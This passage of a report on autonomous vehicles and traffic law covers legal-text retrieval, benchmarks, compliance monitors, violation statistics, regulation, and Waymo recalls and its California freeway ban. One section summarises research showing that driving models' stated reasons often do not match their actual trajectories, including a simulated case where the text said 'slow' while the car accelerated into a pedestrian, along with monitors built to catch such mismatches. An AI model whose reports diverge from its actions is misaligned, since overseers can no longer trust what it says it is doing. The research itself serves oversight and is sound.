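1. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, describes the scene from the car's cameras and writes a search query.
2. Search software compares the query with a library of legal texts, first by paragraph and then by sentence, and keeps the five closest sentences.
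3. A language model picks out the rules that apply and sorts them into legal duties and safety advice.
4. The model judges each action open to the car, such as turning left at constant speed or turning left while braking. An action that breaks a duty is non-compliant, and one that breaks a duty or a piece of advice is unsafe. The system selects actions that are both compliant and safe.

The Boston library held parts of the city's traffic rules, state law and the state driver's manual, as well as 12 court cases and 10 unwritten customs. Cai and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios with 76 possible actions in total. The model judged 82% of the actions correctly without the library and all of them with it. The system was right on 32 of 35 recorded scenes in which traffic law mattered.

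The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Cai and colleagues drew their scenarios from Boston's rules and driver's manual and described the scenes in text, so the test could not reveal errors by the vision model. One of the judgements they count as correct is also doubtful. For a car on the through road at a T-junction, the system retrieved a manual passage advising drivers who may have the right of way to check that others are yielding. It then judged continuing at constant speed to be illegal, although the passage reads like advice.

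The manual's text helped most with exceptions. In one scenario, a school bus had stopped on a divided road, where the manual allows drivers to pass. Without the manual, the model wrongly judged passing illegal.

The system has never controlled a car. In road tests on the UCLA campus, a human drove while it ran in the background. Retrieval and judgement took 2 seconds with a full explanation, during which a car at 13.4 m/s travels 27 metres. The car that was 30 metres from a yellow light would be 3 metres from the line when the explanation arrived. With only verdicts and rule numbers, retrieval and judgement took 0.67 seconds, during which the car travels 9 metres. Cai and colleagues consider the system fast enough for broad decisions made about once a second, with other software planning the trajectory.

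Finding the right passage is harder in a larger body of law. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a small language model match 310 Chinese legal provisions to the road features they covered, from a list of 227. The model found 96% of the correct features, but only 19% of the features it chose were correct. For example, it often linked provisions that mentioned only traffic lights to intersections as well. Ordinary retrieval raised the share of correct choices to 40%, and a method that trains a short added input for each feature raised it to 76%. Matching a provision to the wrong scene could lead a planner to forbid a legal manoeuvre, and missing a relevant provision could lead it to permit an illegal one.

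### What the written rule changes

*GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) is the largest comparison of models with and without the rule. It has 5,053 multiple-choice questions about road scenes in China, India, Japan, Singapore, the UK and the US. The right answer depends on local law, and the model has to work out the country from the image. The table gives the share of correct answers for three of the models, with and without the image and the relevant rule.

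| Model | Question only | With image | With rule | With image and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 45.5% | 60.1% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 48.5% | 61.0% | 65.5% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.2% | 58.8% | 64.6% | 77.7% |

Adding the rule raised scores by 12 to 19 points for models that also had the image. The gain was largest where local signs are unusual. On questions about what was visible in Japanese scenes, one model went from 16% to 82%, because it had often detected the triangular stop sign without identifying its meaning. But all three models did better with the rule and no image than with the image and no rule, so the rule's wording must often have narrowed the answer options by itself, and a car choosing a trajectory has no such list of options.

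Ma and colleagues also gave the models a rule that did not match the scene. Accuracy dropped noticeably because the models followed the text without checking it against the image. Giving them the whole six-country handbook was not consistently better than giving them only the relevant rule. A real car's map shows which country it is in, so the car's main risk is retrieving the wrong passage from that country's law, the error that Jian and colleagues measured.

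The evidence from planners is much thinner. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (2024) took a planner trained on recordings from Singapore and tested it in Boston, where people drive on the other side of the road. Guidelines drawn from the local traffic code reduced its average distance from the human driver's path from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, and its collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%. Those gains are negligible, and the test measured similarity to a human driver instead of compliance with traffic law. According to the paper, the method is also too slow to run inside a planner.

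Cai and colleagues tested a change of country by replacing the Boston documents with Singapore's. The system then correctly rejected a right turn on red, which Boston allows. They show only this case, and a model might reject the turn without reading any law, because traffic in Singapore keeps left and a right turn there crosses oncoming traffic.

None of these experiments measures how often a car breaks the law with and without the written rule. As *TrafficSignBench* (2026) points out, tests that only compare a planned trajectory with a recorded one cannot reveal violations, because the planner never drives the car.

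Replacing a document is still much quicker than retraining a network, and engineers can give a new law its effective date. However, they would have to retest the car afterward. Cai and colleagues' system keeps only five sentences, so a new document can push out a sentence needed in another scene.

### Stated reasons and actual trajectories

Since 2025, many researchers have moved to vision-language-action models, in which one network takes in camera images and produces both text and a trajectory. Examples include Nvidia's Alpamayo models and UCLA's AutoVLA. The text usually gives a manoeuvre and a reason, such as slowing down for a pedestrian. These models do not normally look up the law, but an engineer could add a rule to their text input. That would help only if the text affects the trajectory.

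Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by editing a model's reasons but not the images. They measured how far the trajectory moved when they replaced "nudge left" with "nudge right", for example, and subtracted the movement that a harmless rewording caused. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. The table shows the average movement on the same set of 349 real driving events.

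| Model | Decision rewritten | Reasons deleted | Cameras blanked | Trajectory ended on the side named in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.64 m | under 0.01 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 (46%) |

AutoVLA's written reasons usually match its trajectory, but their content has little effect on it. Deleting the reasons changed the trajectory more than reversing them did, so the network seems to depend on having some text, whatever its content. The reasons and the trajectory probably agree because the network derives both from the same images. An engineer who added "stop for school buses" to such a model's reasons could not count on the car stopping.

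Alpamayo 1.5 responds more to the content of its text, although a contrary decision in the text still moved the trajectory only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. The direction it stated matched the direction it took poorly, but this may be partly an artefact of how Manalu and colleagues measured direction. They looked at which side the trajectory ended on, and on a right-hand bend, a car that nudges left within its lane still ends up to the right.

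Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, avoided that problem by judging each trajectory against the lane. They examined 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5 in simulation and found 50 of the reasons unreliable, mostly because the images did not support them. One reason cited a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Of the 100 trajectories with reliable reasons, 26 did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74.

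The sample favoured unusual situations, so these rates do not describe ordinary driving. The gap between 27% and 3% still suggests that the text can be useful even when it does not control the car, because a mismatch between the stated plan and the trajectory is a warning sign. Yu and colleagues built a monitor that detects these mismatches, but it raises many false alarms and misses dangerous trajectories that match the plan.

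Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasons with contradictory ones and saw no change in the trajectory, but they tested only one scene. Yu and colleagues cite a simulator study, *VLADriveBench*, which found that the model's reasons do affect its actions. Given these results and Manalu and colleagues' larger test, the model's text most likely has a modest effect on its driving.

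Chembu and colleagues also compared 13 models and found almost no correlation (−0.1) between how well a model answered questions about causes in a scene and how accurate its trajectories were. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate link, but a developer still should not take good answers as evidence of good driving.

The worst mismatch was in a model called MindDrive, whose stated speed decision contradicted its planned trajectory in 83.5% of frames (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026, *Commit2Drive*). In one simulated run, the model's text repeatedly gave a slow or moderate speed while its trajectory accelerated, and the car hit a pedestrian.

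To reduce the mismatch, they had the model attach a number to each decision. It chooses to stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate, and gives a target distance for stopping or a target speed for the other three. During training, it had to produce a suitable trajectory for every safe and legal decision in a scene, not only the one the expert driver made. This cut the mismatch to 1.8%.

Once the car is moving, the model replans at every step, and in 52.4% of frames the movement that followed no longer matched the stated decision. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the model learns to follow its decisions, but nothing guarantees that it will.

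Because the decision has a fixed format, ordinary code can also produce it. Zhang and colleagues added one rule for red lights and one for imminent collisions without retraining the model, which carried out the rules' commands. Producing a decision with a rule took 5 milliseconds instead of 36. Over ten simulated routes, the driving score, which penalises traffic violations, fell from 53.1 to 51.6. Ten routes are too few to draw a firm conclusion from that drop, but the rules did not visibly improve the driving.

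### "Stop for a school bus"

The sentence "stop for a school bus" leaves out most of what a planner needs, such as when the car may go again. Under the Texas statute violated in the Austin cases, drivers may go once the bus moves off, its driver waves them on, or the signals are switched off.

The statute doesn't specify a stopping distance, so an engineer has to choose one, say 6 metres from the bus. With a half-second response and braking at 3 m/s², a car travelling at 13.4 m/s needs about 37 metres to stop, so it must start to respond 43 metres from the bus. Waiting 0.67 seconds for a language model's decision first raises that distance to 52 metres, and waiting for the full explanation raises it to 69.

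The stop lasts as long as the signals do, perhaps 40 seconds, so a system that judges the scene once a second has to be right 40 times in a row. If each judgment has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the car sets off too early in about a third of stops. Errors on nearly identical images tend to repeat, so the true figure would probably be lower, but 99% accuracy is still not good enough. A few lines of code can hold the car still until the signals have been off for two seconds.

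Before moving off, the software must determine whether the bus's signals are off or just hidden, for example by a van. It must also check for children, since a student was still in the road in one of the Austin incidents. A bus driver's wave is harder to define in code, and a vision-language model may well be better at recognising it.

These choices suggest using the language model to determine whether the law applies, including exceptions such as the divided road, and code to handle the distance, the waiting and the release. Somebody has to choose numbers even when a system uses legal text only in training. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) turned the UK Highway Code's advice on following distance into a formula that the Code does not contain, in which a base distance is multiplied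 by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road and vehicle.

### Language in cars on the road

Public information about commercial fleets is limited. Waymo said in 2025 that its driving model includes a vision-language component, trained with Google's Gemini, that helps interpret rare scenes such as a vehicle on fire. This brings a language model into driving decisions, but to understand the scene rather than to consult statutes. Tesla's account of rules emerging from imitation suggests that they come from recorded driving, but leaves open whether language plays any part inside the network.

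Some developers keep language out of the car altogether. *XCoT-VLA* (2026), a research model, uses text only to explain recorded manoeuvres during training.

The best-documented case of words changing a driverless car's behavior on a public road is still a remote agent's wrong answer to a Waymo car on East Oltorf Street in Austin.

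## Checking compliance and correcting it after deployment

A car can break a traffic rule whether its planner encodes the rule as a formula, a reward or text. After deployment, developers and authorities need ways to detect violations and stop them from recurring. They can detect them by using software to check the car's driving, putting the car through staged tests, or relying on police officers and cameras.

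### Monitors

A monitor is software that checks whether the car's actual movements follow traffic rules. It can only record a violation or raise a warning, whereas a safety filter replaces a bad plan before the car drives it. Engineers can run a monitor live in the car or later on its logs.

The best-known monitor built for this purpose comes from a group led by researchers at Tsinghua University and the Beijing Institute of Technology. *No driver, No Regulation?* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) starts from the problem that nobody can hold a driverless car to the law without knowing which behaviours violate it. It splits traffic laws into small propositions that software can compute, much like the predicates in the German formulas. A later version, *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (Nature Communications, 2024), describes the monitor as trigger-based and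 hierarchical.

A trigger is the condition that makes a law apply. China's expressway rules, for example, require a car travelling above 100 km/h to stay at least 100 metres behind the vehicle ahead in its lane. The trigger is met when the car is on an expressway, is travelling above 100 km/h and has a vehicle ahead in its lane, and the software needs to check the gap only then. Checking triggers first saves computing time, because most laws do not apply at any given moment. It also makes it easier to avoid the mistake behind the German stop-sign figure, which counted drivers who never met a stop sign as compliant.

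The expressway rule includes a number, but some other Chinese rules do not. Under one such rule, a car changing lanes must not affect the normal driving of vehicles in the lane it enters. The group calls the missing number a compliance threshold, proposes deriving it from how people drive, and analyses how sensitive the results are to the threshold chosen. The group also tested the monitor on recordings of Chinese drivers and in a real vehicle, where it ran fast enough for live use.

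Thresholds derived from real driving depend on how the recorded drivers behave. Suppose engineers decide that a lane change affects the car behind if that car has to brake harder than it does in 95% of recorded lane changes. By construction, 5% of human lane changes then count as illegal, whatever lawmakers intended. If 4% of an automated car's lane changes exceed the threshold, engineers know that it changes lanes about as considerately as other drivers. That is useful, but it doesn't show whether either obeys the law. The same method would produce a laxer rule in a city where drivers cut in aggressively.

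For some rules, a live monitor also cannot reach a verdict in time. The stop-sign formula depends only on past events, so the monitor has a verdict when the car crosses the line. But the German rule for a car that goes first at an intersection requires it to clear the other vehicle's path at least a second before that vehicle arrives. Until the other vehicle arrives, the monitor can only predict whether the car will comply. Software that checks the logs afterwards has a record of the whole scene, so it can give a firmer answer, but too late to help the car.

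*Digitization of traffic laws* describes a live monitor, also running on a test car, that suggests how to get back into compliance as well as keeping a record.

A monitor, like a safety filter, usually shares the errors of the car's perception, so if the software misses a stop sign, the log shows no violation. The Austin school district's bus cameras caught violations by Waymo cars because they did not depend on the cars' perception.

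### Violation rates

Violations are much more common than crashes, so measuring their rate takes far less driving. If human drivers break a certain rule once every 100 miles, 10,000 miles of driving gives about 100 violations, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Mobileye's researchers calculated that validating their target of one fatal crash per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles.

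Even so, published comparisons of robotaxis with human drivers mostly cover crashes. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo does not seem to have published an equivalent figure for traffic violations, and the counts disclosed through recalls lack a good denominator.

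A violation rate can change greatly depending on whether it is calculated over all rides or only those where the rule applies. Waymo reported 11 cases of its cars entering closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November 2026. AI Directory's *First responders say Waymo robotaxis delays emergencies* gives the company's volume earlier in the year as about 500,000 paid rides a week. At that pace, there was one incident per 260,000 rides, but most rides never meet a closed freeway lane. If one ride in a thousand did, the cars met about 2,900 closures and entered 11 of them, or one in 260, a rate that would make a human driver a danger to road workers.

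Such a rate can be compared with that of human drivers only if both are measured the same way. Human violations are usually recorded only when an officer or a camera catches them, while a robotaxi records every metre it drives. A company that reported all its own violations would therefore look worse than it is when compared with ticket statistics. One fair method is to observe all vehicles with the same instrument, as the Austin buses do. A fleet could also run its monitor on the cars around it, though it measures them less precisely than its own vehicles.

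The other difficulty is choosing which human drivers to compare the car with. In the German motorway recordings, 63% of vehicles broke at least one rule within seconds, so an autonomous car could follow the rules better than the average driver and still break the law often.

### Scenario tests

In a staged test, the tester knows how many times the car met the situation, so a failure rate can be calculated. NHTSA is developing what it calls national competency standards for how automated cars perform. US law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective, and NHTSA says in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* that these would be the first in the world to meet that requirement. The safety newsletter *Mid-Summer News* reports that NHTSA is aiming for driving tests based on "behavioral competencies" by 2028.

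Because these tests must be objective, they favour measurable rules, such as stopping behind the line, over rules like driving considerately. They also need many repetitions. If a car passes the same test 20 times without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 passes. Repetition is easier in simulation, but the results then depend on the simulator's accuracy. Developers can also train a car on any published test, so a perfect score becomes weaker evidence each year unless the testers keep changing the scenes.

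### Police notices in California

Until July 2026, California police had few ways to act when a driverless car broke a moving-traffic law. AutoSpies reports that they could cite one only for parking, so an officer in San Bruno who watched a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn in September 2025 could not write a ticket.

California's DMV adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), officers who see an alleged violation have been able since 1 July to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. Wheelfront reports that the deadline is 24 hours for serious violations and that a noncompliance notice carries no fine. The DMV can also demand information from a manufacturer with a "Preliminary Information Notice".

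The DMV will investigate each notice and decide what, if anything, the company has to fix, according to a department statement that The Washington Times (2026) quotes from another newspaper. If the company cannot fix the problem, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit. For a company with thousands of cars, that threat is far more serious than a traffic fine, but only if the department is willing to use it, as it was in November.

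Like tickets, notices require an officer to be there. An opinion piece in the San Francisco Examiner, which *Mid-Summer News* also links to, argues that robotaxi companies should report their own major violations even when no police officer saw them. A monitor would make this technically easy, but the company would then choose the thresholds that decide what counts as a violation, so a regulator would have to set them in advance or audit them.

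When a human driver contests a ticket, a judge may decide what a vague rule means. German courts set a figure for overtaking speed this way. If the DMV and the company settle notices by agreement, few will produce a ruling that other developers can use.

### What the law asks for

Authorities can require the car to obey listed rules or to achieve a result, such as driving as safely as a good human driver. Most now do some of both.

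| Law | Obeying rules | Result | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's DMV regulations | Design the car to comply with the Vehicle Code, except where safety requires otherwise | No unreasonable risk to the public | The DMV |
| US federal defect law | None specific to driving behaviour | No unreasonable risk to safety | NHTSA, then the courts |
| UN Regulation 157 | Comply with the traffic rules of the country where the car is driving | No collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable | The national approval authority |
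| EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles | Comply with the traffic rules of the country | Evidence that the car is safe enough, with an indicative figure | The national approval authority |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | An acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | The transport secretary |

Britain's law is the only one in the table that treats legality as a matter of degree. To be authorised, a car must be able to drive itself "safely and legally", and the Act defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Developers could in principle meet this standard with a violation rate measured by a monitor, but the Act does not set an acceptable rate.

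The transport secretary has to answer that question in a statement of safety principles, after consulting the industry, road users and road-safety groups. The principles must be written to make the cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. British law already uses nearly the same phrase for people, who commit careless driving if they fall below what is expected of a competent and careful driver. This standard is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, but somebody still has to turn "careful" into metres and seconds, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety tries to do. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

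The UN and EU texts sound stricter about obeying traffic law because they require compliance without mentioning risk. In practice, an approval authority still has to decide how many lapses in a test are too many. The EU regulation also gives an indicative figure for deaths of one per ten million hours of operation. That is a tenth of the human rate Mobileye's researchers assumed, and a hundred times the rate they set as a target.

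Neither text specifies what a car should do when it can only continue by breaking a rule, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down truck. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the car to bring itself to a safe state and propose manoeuvres to a human supervisor, who can approve one remotely. This leaves the judgement to a person, but it causes a delay and depends on what the supervisor understands about the scene. Waymo's remote agent in Michigan had the same kind of job.

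In every row of the table, the developer is the first to interpret a vague rule, either by writing the threshold or by picking the training data. The authority usually reviews that interpretation only after something has gone wrong.

### NHTSA's demand over emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless systems about a problem that no single traffic rule covers. In the letter, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency crews. Cars had driven straight into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

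Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", safety engineers' term for a hazard that exists without any malfunction because the system was never good enough for the situation. He also rejected the defence that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Both points make it harder for a company to answer a defect claim by arguing that its software worked as designed.

The letter called for action but set no performance standard. NHTSA told companies to put resources into the problem immediately and to present their solutions in meetings by the end of the month. It warned that it would use its enforcement powers against companies that left significant safety concerns unaddressed. The letter named no company or incident. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) discussed the letter alongside a proposal in Congress, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act.

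The demand is hard to encode because an emergency scene suspends ordinary rules. A car may have to cross a solid line, reverse, or stop at a green light because an officer signals it to. A planner that follows every encoded rule can still block a fire engine. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) mentions a Waymo car that partly blocked a fire route in Dallas in late May.

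Waymo did not immediately comment, according to CarPro's *NHTSA To Driverless Cars* (2026). The company had earlier said that it had trained more than 35,000 emergency responders to deal with its cars. But AI Directory reports that a police leader in Austin complained that the cars often ignored officers' hand signals, despite what Waymo had told responders. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its software because its cars could drive into heavy smoke at a fire scene.

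Waymo's November recall over hand signals shows that the complaint was justified. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that Waymo had sent out an update for this fault before filing the recall.

California's new rules let emergency officials keep autonomous vehicles out of an area without relying on the planner to recognise the emergency. Companies must answer officials' calls within 30 seconds. Officials can also send an electronic request that marks off an area, and the company must then direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The planner must still recognise a fire itself in the first few minutes, before anyone has sent a request.

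### Code, retraining and restrictions

A company that has found a fault can change the code, retrain a network or restrict where and when the cars drive.

Changing code suits a fault that engineers can locate, such as a wrong priority between two duties or a feature like Tesla's rolling stop. Retraining suits a fault in what the network has learned, such as failing to recognise an unusual layout of cones, but it requires examples of the failure. After either change, engineers have to retest the car. They can replay every logged encounter with a closed lane through the new software and use a monitor to count the violations before any car uses it on the road.

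Engineers can apply a restriction without understanding the fault. They need only a condition that covers the places where the fault occurs, and a company that owns its fleet can apply that condition within hours. Passengers lose some service, and the fault stays in the software. The table compares three of Waymo's faults.

| Fault | Event that prompted action | Restriction | Software fix on all cars |
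|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | None | 17 November 2025 |
| Entering flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | Still in development in May 2026 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 18 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 29 June 2026 |

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove in. Perception worked, but the planner chose the wrong response. According to Waymo's description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect was that on faster roads the car might slow for such water but not stop.

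Waymo restricted the fleet the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall, which covered 3,791 units, more than the roughly 3,500 in press reports.

Under the restriction, the car no longer has to decide whether it can cross the water in front of it, but Waymo has to decide in advance which roads might flood. Waymo can close too many roads without much harm, since closing a dry road only means losing some rides. But if a storm flooded a street nobody had marked, the car would still have the original fault.

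NHTSA recorded the restriction as an interim remedy. Its *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. It is unclear whether Waymo has since finished it.

### Construction zones

Waymo changed its software to handle construction zones better, but the problem recurred. The first incidents were in Phoenix, where one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned freeway works. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. The cars ran identical software, so they made the same mistake when they encountered identical cones.

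Waymo stopped freeway driving again the next day. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second possibility is the same kind of fault as the school-bus one, because the software would have put one safety duty ahead of a more important one.

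The recall covered 3,871 units. Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them more appropriately against other hazards, and slow the car down when it might be in one. Slowing down is sensible because it limits the harm when recognition fails. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

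Rivers reports that Waymo's cars were in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo recorded no collisions or injuries. The June software was not enough to prevent these incidents, but it may have made them less frequent. Nobody outside the company can tell, because the number of freeway miles the cars drove and the number of closures they passed are not public.

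On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. It briefly used the shoulder before an officer swerved in front of it. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order covers Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

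*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones despite earlier corrective steps. Waymo, which called the episodes largely isolated, stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. When it filed a second recall over closed lanes later that month, the remedy was again to keep the cars off freeways while engineers worked on the software.

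Unlike the earlier restrictions, this one can't be lifted by the company alone in California. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and that it has set no timeline. The DMV also hasn't published a figure for how reliable the system must be.

A rough calculation suggests how much driving such proof might take. If Waymo's cars repeated the freeway driving of those 40 days with no incidents, the usual statistical rule would put the true number at three or fewer, a fall of at least 73% from 11. The evidence would be weaker because several incidents happened together at one site. While the order stands, the cars cannot repeat that driving in California without a driver. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, but this will produce far fewer miles.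 It can add simulated closures and replayed logs, but the June software had presumably passed similar tests before the cars went back on the freeway.
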